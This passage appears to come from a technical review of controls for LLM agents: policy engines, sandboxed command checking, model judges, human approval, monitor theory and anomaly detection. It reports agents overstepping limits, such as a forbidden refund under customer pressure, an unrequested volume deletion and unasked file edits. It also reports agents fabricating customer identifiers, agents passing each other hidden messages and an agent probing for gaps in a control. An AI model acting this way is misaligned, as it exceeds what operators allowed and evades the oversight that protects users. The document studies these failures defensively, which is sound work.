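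| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 0% |

There were only 17 adversarial scenarios, so each accounts for about 6 percentage points, and small differences in the last column mean little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still stands out because it followed the policy in most ordinary tasks but often broke it when a customer pushed. In one scenario, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and the model attempted it even though its instructions prohibited this.

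Agent-C's 100% follows from its design, because it executes only calls that its solver has found compatible with the rules. Kamath and colleagues include a proof. The rules can still differ from the policy they represent. The shop's policy permits refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formal rule as printed accepts any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card". On its own, that rule would not check whether the card belongs to the customer. The checks also take time. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks averaged 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

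### Commands with hidden effects

The effect of an order lookup is known before it runs, but the effect of a shell command may not be. If a command runs a script, the command's text doesn't show which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a November paper from Google DeepMind and collaborators, addresses this by running each command provisionally and then deciding whether to keep the results.

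The command runs in a temporary layer on top of the real file system, and a proxy holds its outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into basic actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules permit these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

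Tether remembers earlier actions by means of sensitivity labels. Each file has a label, such as public, internal, sensitive or secret, and so does the agent's context. In simplified form, the labels change as follows:

- Copying a file gives the destination the source's label.
- Reading a file raises the context's label to the file's label, if that is higher.
- Writing to a file raises the file's label to the context's label, if that is higher.

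Suppose an agent uploads a public status report to an outside website, which the rules allow. It then overwrites the report with a sensitive inventory and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the file now has a sensitive label. The label would remain on the inventory through any number of intermediate copies.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, sends secret data to an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether has translated the system calls correctly, which the researchers tested rather than proved, using generated scripts and an AI agent that tried to evade the rules. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed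 the gaps it exposed.

In replayed recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 that contained an attack and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which an operator might well want to stop. In another 17, the agent had read secret files, for example because a text search of the whole disk opened them.

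The 344 attacks include only recordings in which Tether could model every action, so recordings with background processes or database queries were left out. Sistla and colleagues also revised the policy after checking earlier versions against benchmark recordings. Both choices probably make the results better than an operator would get on unfamiliar tasks.

### Where the rules come from

People write many of these rules by hand, which is slow. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux, took the security community around five years of work.

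Language models can write rules too, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, which caught 87.26% of risky code. Its rules for the robot agent were usually right when they flagged something (95.56% precision) but missed 29% of the hazards, and its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy for Agent-C, and those rules did as well as handwritten ones in a test with Qwen3-8B. The retail policy may be easier to translate because much of it is already written as precise conditions.

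*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automates the translation of a written policy into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules from the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's own software then checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. Finally, a smaller Gemini model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, and Gemini 3 Pro uses its comments to write another draft.

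Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used an 88-rule policy from earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who had hand-coded 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues report that their translation covers more of the policy than the hand-coded rules did, but they don't say how many of the 88 rules it covers. Their published files contain 19 Cedar rules drawn from 17 numbered provisions of the policy, and another 20 that Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed separately from restrictions in Hong and colleagues' software.

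The Cedar rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, but they also blocked 253 of the 259 runs on the benchmark's ordinary tasks in which it tried to do so. Blocking every write would have produced almost the same results. Some of the blocks on ordinary tasks may have been correct, since the two most often triggered rules require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. The runs were recordings, so the agent could not ask for confirmation after a refusal. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent could have completed under the rules.

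The published rules also illustrate several kinds of translation error:

- An early rule blocked every request marked urgent, although the policy allows urgency when the user asks for it. The researchers replaced it.
- Another rule, from Hong and colleagues' software, requires any stated priority for a service request to be "stat", meaning urgent. Combined with the corrected rule, it leaves the agent only one way to make a routine request, which is to omit the priority.
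- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar version blocks queries for more than 50 records, so it would allow 50 irrelevant ones.
- The policy requires an allergy check before a prescription. The Cedar version looks for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's messages, and a user might write "none" about something else.

Other provisions, such as those against pasting full records into a reply or claiming success without verifying it, have no Cedar version. A program would have to interpret the agent's text to enforce them.

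Cedar also has no memory of earlier actions, so separate code works out facts such as whether the user has confirmed a write and passes them to Cedar with each request. Cedar's checks on the rules do not catch errors in that code.

### Fixed rules and model judges

An operator can also have a second language model judge each proposed action. The judge receives the action and some of the conversation, then decides whether to allow the action. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way.

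Sistla and colleagues ran auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, on the same recordings as Tether. They tried it with its default instructions and again with the text of Tether's policy.

| Benchmark | Control | Attacks blocked | Harmless recordings stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% | 2.3% |
| | Auto mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
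| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% | 5.0% |
| | Auto mode, default | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

The comparison gives Tether an advantage, since it covers only recordings that Tether can model and uses a policy tuned on these benchmarks. The judge with the policy still stopped fewer harmless recordings on LinuxArena than Tether did, while missing only 2 of 145 attacks.

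The judge applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently, and its verdict on the same recording could change between runs. It also missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because it had access to the command but not to what the script did. Tether detected these attacks by monitoring the scripts' effects.

A judge is more useful when an action's harm depends on what the action means. If an agent is allowed to edit a program and inserts a deliberate flaw, the edit looks like any other in the record of file changes and network requests. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest recordings and 22.1% of LinuxArena recordings require this kind of interpretation, and that no formal rule engine could handle them.

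A judge can also compare an action with the user's request, even if nobody has written a rule for that action. At PocketOS, a judge could have flagged the volume deletion because nobody had asked for it. A fixed rule that held all volume deletions for approval would also have worked, if someone had thought to write it and the engine had recognised the request as a deletion.

Judges make mistakes when they lack context. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that auto mode may allow a risky action if the user's intent is unclear or the model knows too little about the surrounding system, and that it may also block harmless actions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic but missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

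A judge that reads an attacker's text is also vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike a fixed rule on refund amounts. DynaGuard's weak results in Kamath and colleagues' tests show that adding a judge does not guarantee safety. Qwen3-32B did harm in slightly more adversarial retail scenarios with DynaGuard than without it, although the difference was only about one scenario in 17.

An operator can combine fixed rules with a judge. Fixed rules run in milliseconds and suit limits that the operator can state exactly, such as amounts, destinations and required steps. A judge needs another model call, so the operator may want to use one only for actions that the rules don't settle.

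### Approval by a person

When a policy engine holds an action, someone has to review it. AEGIS shows the reviewer the tool's name, its full arguments and the reasons for the warning. The agent stays paused while AEGIS checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes. An expired request should count as a refusal, since otherwise an attacker could get an action through when nobody is at work.

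People who receive many permission requests tend to stop reading them carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe.

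In an Anthropic experiment, researchers inserted a dangerous command among the permission requests that 1,053 paid testers received while coding. The software blog Hyrax reports that 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed steady.

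Paid testers may take less care than engineers protecting their own company's database, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss because it compares testers with other testers in the same experiment. Adding such reviewers to auto mode would also help only modestly. If their errors were independent of the judge's, having them review everything it allowed would reduce missed commands from 11% to about 9.5%.

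After these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans. It had earlier described the feature as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" (quoted in Resilient Cyber). Reviewers can probably stay careful only if they get few requests. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack, an engine with Tether's 4.7% false alarm rate would interrupt about 47 harmless sessions for each real attack, and reviewers would soon expect false alarms.

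An operator can reduce the number of requests for human review by choosing a suitable threshold. Suppose a shop issues 1,000 refunds a day, of which 600 exceed $20 and 15 exceed $200. A reviewer can properly check 15 refunds a day, but not 600. The $200 threshold leaves more small refunds unchecked, so the shop might combine it with a daily limit on the total amount refunded.

Asking people to approve a whole plan may also work better than asking about each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. The rate for plans may also be higher because users often reject safe ones that aren't what they want. An approved plan doesn't settle the details of each action, so the engine still has to check the individual calls.

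Approval protects the user only if it applies to the exact action the agent then takes. The medical policy in Mondl and colleagues' test requires the user to confirm the exact content of each write, but their Cedar rule checks only that the agent restated the patient's identity and that the user then confirmed. If a doctor confirmed the right patient, the rule would let the agent record a dose the doctor had never seen.

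## What action checks can and cannot guarantee

A policy engine can reliably hold every refund above $200, but no program that checks actions as they arrive can enforce every rule an operator might want. Even when a policy engine enforces a rule perfectly, the agent may not finish its task.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor is a program that watches another program's steps as they happen. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors with a single power, which is to halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties. These are rules whose violation always shows at a definite point in the run:

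if a run breaks the rule, there is a step *i* such that every run with the same first *i* steps also breaks it

"Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it halts the program at any attempt to send.

The proof depends on what a monitor can observe. It observes only one run, so it has to check that run without comparing it with others. It also observes only the steps taken so far. If those steps break the rule, it has to act immediately, even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the program might stop before reaching that step.

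Some familiar security goals fail these tests. Whether a program leaks a secret can depend on what it would have output if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. The rule "everyone who asks for access eventually gets it" fails because access might still come later, so no finite run breaks the rule.

With a deadline of, say, 60 seconds, the access rule becomes a safety property, because a violation is certain once someone has waited longer than that. A monitor still can't enforce the rule, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock or grant access. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

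When a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one. At the extreme, it can prevent every violation by forbidding every action. A less extreme rule, such as forbidding all messages after a file read, prevents some leaks but also stops harmless messages.

### Holding back and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can also suppress an action without halting the program, or insert an action of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

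A rule might require that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation. A payment without a confirmation doesn't yet break the rule, so a monitor that can only halt the program has no definite point at which to halt it. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both, so no payment goes out unless the program confirms it.

This works only if the payment can wait. An agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. If the confirmation has to include the payment's receipt number, for example, the agent can't write it while the payment is held. Tether holds back file changes and network requests in a similar way, but only until it has checked the command that produced them.

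### What changes with agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents, which differ from the programs in the classical theory in four ways. A rule may depend on a judgement that a model can get wrong, such as whether an email contains personal data. Many actions are irreversible. An action's arguments can take an unlimited number of values, so nobody can list every forbidden call. Text from outsiders can also influence what the agent proposes. Ray's theorems address these problems separately.

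A gate is a control that decides on each action before it runs. It must never let a violation through or interfere with a run that follows the rule. Ray proved that a gate whose judgements are all correct can meet both requirements only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the moment of violation. The payment rule fails because the gate has to allow the payment, in case a confirmation follows, and then can't take it back.

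Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. Suppose it may send each recipient at most $500 a day. The gate keeps a separate total for each recipient *k* and day *w*, and allows a transfer of *v* dollars only if

*spent*(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ 500

The assistant sends a supplier $300 and then $150, for a total of $450. The gate blocks a further $100 because the total would reach $550, but it allows $50. A transfer to another supplier counts toward a different total. The gate enforces this rule exactly, as long as the date comes from a trusted clock.

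Now suppose the assistant must never email personal data to an unapproved address. Checking the address is easy, but recognising personal data takes a judge that sometimes fails. Let *β* be the share of violations the judge misses, *q* the share of proposed actions that are violations, and *H* the number of actions in a task. If errors are independent,

chance that at least one violation gets through = 1 − (1 − *qβ*)ᴴ

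With *β* = 5%, *q* = 10% and 20 actions, the chance is 9.5%. If all 20 actions are violations, it is 64%.

An operator can limit this risk by calibrating the judge on known violations, choosing a threshold that keeps its miss rate below a target. To keep the risk below *δ* for a task of *H* actions, Ray sets the target for each action at *δ*/*H*, or 0.25% for a 5% risk over 20 actions. The guarantee holds only if violations in real use resemble those used for calibration. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to *η*, the bound on the risk rises to *δ* + *Hη*.

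In Ray's tests, useful guarantees were hard to get. Ray gave 23 judges 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, 35 of which were attack goals. With a 5% target for a single decision, calibration made every judge block everything because the sample was too small. Calibration adds an allowance of 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* known violations, and each half of the data had only 17 or 18, so the allowance alone exceeded 5%. With a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

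Ray then added a short false claim that an administrator had approved the action. This raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. With an increase of 20 points, the risk bound exceeds 100% within five actions and no longer guarantees anything.

Ray also examined whether software can find faulty rules in advance. A rule that could never block anything, for example, is probably a mistake. No program can detect such mistakes in every case if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test them for zero. Full detection is possible if counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, as in the $500 limit.

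### How a block changes the rest of the task

A blocked agent may stop, find a permitted alternative or try another violation. Ray proved that an operator can't predict a gate's effect on whole tasks from the judge's error rates and recordings made without the gate. Two agents can behave identically until the first block, after which one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on replayed recordings, so their results show which actions it blocks but not what the agents would have done next.

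Ray ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a gate to measure this effect. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%. However, it stopped 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

### Blocking 94% of unsafe actions

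*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports an apparently much larger gap. In one study, a control blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The survey attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes. It rates the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated the study.

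The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two fairly small models as agents on the τ-bench airline and retail tasks, which Kamath and colleagues also used to test Agent-C. The same model also served as the verifier, checking each proposed action against the policy. After a rejection, the agent received the reason and tried again. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system allowed the third, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of episodes.

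| Agent and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe completion were at least as low without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause them. Overall completion also hardly changed. The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where the agent completed about a fifth of tasks with or without the verifier and almost always broke a rule in doing so.

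That rule was usually the ban on made-up data. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, the agent used an identifier it had not obtained from the customer or the database. In one episode, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted the made-up details.

The verifier was unlikely to stop such searches because its printed instructions were to approve any tool that looks up a customer. The program that scored the episodes, however, counted made-up search details as violations, so the 94% and the 5% are probably based on different definitions of an unsafe action. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result.

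The paper also emphasises that agents rarely recovered after a block. But when no tool returned an error, agents completed 18.7% of the episodes in which the verifier rejected something, compared with 21.3% of those in which it rejected nothing. Most of the failures after a block may therefore reflect how weak these agents were. Agents completed only 7.7% of the episodes with both a rejection and a tool error. The extra planning and checking also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed.

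A high blocking rate doesn't guarantee that a task is safe, because a single missed violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the control catches each one independently with a probability of 94%, the chance of catching them all is only 54%. Even if the control caught every violation, the agent would still have to find another way to complete the task, and there may not be a permitted one.

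### Simple gates that raised task success

Blocking an action can also help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any correctly formed request, even one the written policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

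The researchers added four deterministic gates, short programs that compare a proposed change with the policy and the current database. The gates always return the same result for the same input. One blocks ineligible cancellations, another blocks changes to the number of passengers, a third checks baggage charges, and the last requires the agent to read a record before changing it.

With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when the researchers repeated the experiment with three times as many runs. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five of the original runs rose from 8% to 26%.

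The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation usually makes the task fail. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still succeed. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. All 161 of its blocks were correct, compared with only 2 of the baggage gate's 42. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, because the cancellation gate checked the database instead of relying on what the customer said. Agents without the gates succeeded in at most 1 of 16 runs.

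GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, although that experiment was not repeated. Gates did not help on eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests. Gates also could not make an agent recover. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five times.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy but tested them on the same tasks used to select them, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks. They did not test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The gates also fail open, so if one crashes, the action goes ahead.

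### Checking a plan before acting

A gate can reject a bad step without determining whether a good one exists. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a complete plan, with branches for different tool results, and checking the plan before any tool runs. This kind of analysis falls outside Schneider's theory, which covers monitors that see only the steps of one run and so cannot examine the runs that might follow.

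Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking. The agent plans to look up the booking, calculate how long ago the customer made it, and cancel it if that was 24 hours ago or less. The policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. Soteria converts the plan and the rules into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, a program that can prove such conditions automatically. Dafny finds that the plan could cancel the booking without checking the flights, so Soteria returns the error and the agent revises the plan. The verification also confirms that each tool will receive valid inputs and that the plan can't get stuck.

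The agent may depart from the plan, so a monitor checks every call during execution. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan, which include the missing check. If Soteria can't verify the whole plan after eight retries, it uses the best partly verified version and relies on the monitor for the rest.

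A plan also helps with rules about future actions. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Before the agent starts, Soteria can confirm that every route to completion includes that step, and the monitor checks again at the end.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from τ²-bench's airline and retail sections and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks that involve files and other software. They compared it with no control, with a model judge called NeMo Guardrails, and with two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation, first for the best of these four alternatives and then for Soteria.

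| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria recorded no violations with any model. Part of the gain on retail tasks came from getting the agent to act. With a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required type of change in every task that needed one. Without controls, it did so in 57% of those tasks and often handed the customer to a person instead.

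He and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness need not conflict, but their Toolathlon results are less encouraging. Opus completed 30.2% of those tasks without controls and only 18.6% with Soteria, including tasks in which it committed violations. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents, although it reduced the cost of most Toolathlon tasks.

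Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors is also sometimes uncertain. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. When the researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time, verifying the plans raised success by only 2 points with GPT-5.4-mini and not at all with Gemini. Adding the monitor raised success by 10 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 24 with Gemini. The researchers did not test the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much the plan helped agents recover from blocked actions.

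### The meaning of "no violations"

Soteria's perfect record means the agents broke none of the rules as written, in the actions the monitor could see. The researchers used the same rules to control the agents and to count violations, and they corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. An agent that did nothing would also have broken very few of the rules. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini agents using Soteria had no violations but completed only 11.6% of the tasks.

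The rules may also misstate the policy, as some of Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules did. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Checking their rules by hand took He and colleagues a few hours for each benchmark, but this doesn't rule out gaps.

One of the researchers' examples seems to show such a gap. An agent without controls upgraded a customer's booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The researchers describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their published rules allow agents to upgrade cabins and cancel business-class bookings, so the same steps would apparently pass if the agent also made the required checks.

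Soteria's rules also cover only tool calls, while some of the airline's policy concerns the conversation. The policy in Sah and colleagues' tests requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any irreversible change, but none of the rule categories He and colleagues list for airline tasks includes this requirement. An agent could cancel an eligible booking that the customer had only asked about without the monitor recording a violation.

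## Detecting abnormal behaviour in a running agent

An agent can follow every written rule and still do something nobody wanted, such as cancelling a booking the customer had only asked about. Anomaly detection compares a run (one attempt at a task from start to finish) with how such runs usually go, so it can catch mistakes nobody foresaw. But unusual behaviour is often harmless, and when harmful actions are rare, most alerts are false alarms.

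### Signals and baselines

Most useful signals come from records that operators already keep, such as the policy engine's decisions, the network proxy's logs and the model provider's bill.

| Signal | Possible sign of trouble | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 40 calls a minute from an agent that usually makes 5 | A large batch of legitimate work |
| Repeated identical calls | The same failed search 12 times | Waiting for a slow job to finish |
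| Refused permissions | Refusals on several unrelated resources | Someone changed the agent's role by mistake |
| Destinations | A first connection to an unknown server | A supplier moved its website |
| Data volume | A 2 GB upload where 5 MB is usual | A month-end export |
| Spending | A run that costs ten times the usual amount | A very long document |
| Order of actions | A refund before the customer lookup | A customer who returns to an earlier request |

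An agent's refused and failed actions show what it was trying to do, but they are easy to ignore because the controls worked. When agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, most of their 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes detectors that use explicit signals from detectors that analyse the content of a run directly. Explicit signals give less information about what an action means, but a detector that only counts refusals isn't vulnerable to prompt injection, whereas a model that reads the run can be.

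To judge whether a value is abnormal, an operator needs a baseline, a description of normal behaviour. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Choose one agent and one kind of task. Two hundred websites may be normal for a research agent, while one new website is strange for a payroll agent.
2. Collect perhaps 1,000 past runs and review a sample for problems.
3. For each signal, find the value that only 1% of these runs exceed, and use it as the threshold.
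4. Compare each new run with the baseline while it is in progress, not just at the end.
5. Rebuild the baseline when the model, the instructions or the tools change.

False alarms accumulate across thresholds. If the seven signals were independent and each threshold flagged 1% of normal runs, a normal run would have a 6.8% chance (1 − 0.99⁷) of crossing at least one.

A baseline can also include the abnormal behaviour it is meant to detect. According to OpenAI, agents in its research environment had been leaving one another messages in an internal software store since May, before the July incident. A baseline built from June's logs would have treated these messages as normal.

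### Agents stuck in a loop

An agent that repeats the same failed step wastes money and may keep altering data. A simple detector needs no language model:

1. Combine each call's tool name, arguments and result into a fingerprint, leaving out parts that always change, such as timestamps.
2. Keep the last 20 fingerprints.
3. Raise an alert if the same fingerprint appears five times.
4. To find longer cycles, compare each fingerprint *f*ₜ with the one *p* steps earlier. If *f*ₜ = *f*ₜ₋ₚ for the last 2*p* steps, the agent has gone through the same cycle of *p* calls three times.

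The sequence A, B, A, B, A, B triggers the last test with *p* = 2. The values 20 and five are examples that an operator would tune on normal runs.

The fingerprint should include results because an agent that repeatedly asks for the "next page" of a list is making progress if the pages differ. An agent waiting for a slow job gets the same "still running" answer each time, so that call needs its own time limit. The detector misses reworded repeats, such as searches for "refund policy", "policy on refunds" and "refund rules".

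A language model may recognise abnormal agent behaviour. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 63,484 agent runs, half of them normal. They created each faulty run by altering one step of a good run and having a language model continue from there. About a third of the faulty runs contain loops or other wasted steps. Others fail at the task, or continue when the agent should have stopped because the task was impossible or already complete.

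Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the faults. Training raised the share of anomalies it caught from 69.0% to 82.5%, and 82.9% of the trained model's alerts were correct. Its success at finding the first faulty step and describing what was wrong with it rose more, from 5.5% to 53.8%. Once the faulty step is identified, an agent can return to it instead of starting again.

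Untrained models often overlooked a repeated action if the agent still reached its goal, and a model twice the size did no better overall. A model trained without household tasks detected faults in those tasks almost as well as one trained with them, but its success rate at locating the faults was 38.3% instead of 52.5%. An operator whose tasks differ from the training data might therefore be able to rely on the model to detect a fault but not to locate it.

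### Scoring the order of actions

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on software logs, describes a common way to detect anomalies in a sequence. The detector divides the log into sessions or time windows, converts each into a form a program can compare, and calculates a score. In a simple version, the score measures how improbable each action is, given the action before it:

score = −(1/*n*) × Σ log₂ *P*(*a*ᵢ | *a*ᵢ₋₁)

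Here *n* is the number of actions, *a*ᵢ is the *i*th action, and the first action follows a "start" marker. The score is in bits, and a higher score means a less likely run.

Suppose a shop's agent read an order 1,000 times in its normal runs and issued a refund immediately after 300 of those times. The estimated probability that a refund comes next after reading an order is 0.30. The probabilities of other steps are estimated the same way, with a small amount added to every count so that an unseen step gets a low probability instead of zero.

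In an ordinary run, the agent might look up the customer (0.95), read the order (0.90), issue a refund (0.30) and reply (0.95), for a score of 0.5 bits per action. In another run, it starts with a refund (0.001), issues two more (0.006 each) and then replies (0.95), for a score of 6.2 bits per action. The operator sets the threshold using normal runs left out of the counts, for example at the score that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds.

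Averaging can hide a single bad step. In a run of 200 actions, one 10-bit step raises the average by only about 0.05 bits, so the detector should also check the highest score over any short stretch. Loops can also go undetected. If a retry follows a failed call half the time in normal runs, an endless series of retries scores 1 bit per action, less than the refund step in the ordinary run above.

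This score also leaves out the details of an action. A $20,000 refund scores the same as a $20 one unless the operator counts large and small refunds as different actions. Finer categories need more runs to estimate.

Neural networks can take more of the history and wording into account. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. On synthetic benchmarks, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of anomalies caught, was 0.88 to 0.94, and it took 32 milliseconds. Language models acting as judges scored up to 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds. A half-second delay matters in a fast control system, but many agents take longer than that to choose each action, so for them the cost of running the judge may matter more.

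### Forecasting an unsafe state

A sequence score describes the run so far. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate whether a run will eventually become unsafe. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works as follows:

1. An expert describes the situation with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The expert also marks the unsafe combination.
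2. ProbGuard records 30 runs and counts how often the agent moves from each combination, or state, to each other one. In the example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.
3. For household tasks, it adds one to the count for every possible transition, since 30 runs may not include them all.
4. During a new run, it calculates *P*safe, the probability that the agent never reaches the unsafe state.
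5. If *P*safe falls below a threshold *θ*, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its context.

The counts form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. To see how the calculation works, suppose the stove is on. From the kitchen, the agent turns it off and finishes 80% of the time and leaves 20% of the time. Once outside, it stays away too long 30% of the time and returns 70% of the time. If *x* is the chance of an unsafe ending from the kitchen and *y* the chance from outside, then

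*x* = 0.2*y* and *y* = 0.3 + 0.7*x*

The solution is *y* = 0.35 and *x* = 0.07, so *P*safe is 93% in the kitchen and 65% outside. With *θ* = 0.9, the alert comes as soon as the agent leaves the kitchen.

The forecast would be 65% whether the agent left ten seconds or nine minutes ago, because the facts in this chain don't distinguish the two. The paper acknowledges that leaving out a relevant fact can make the forecasts wrong.

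They tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to a low *P*safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
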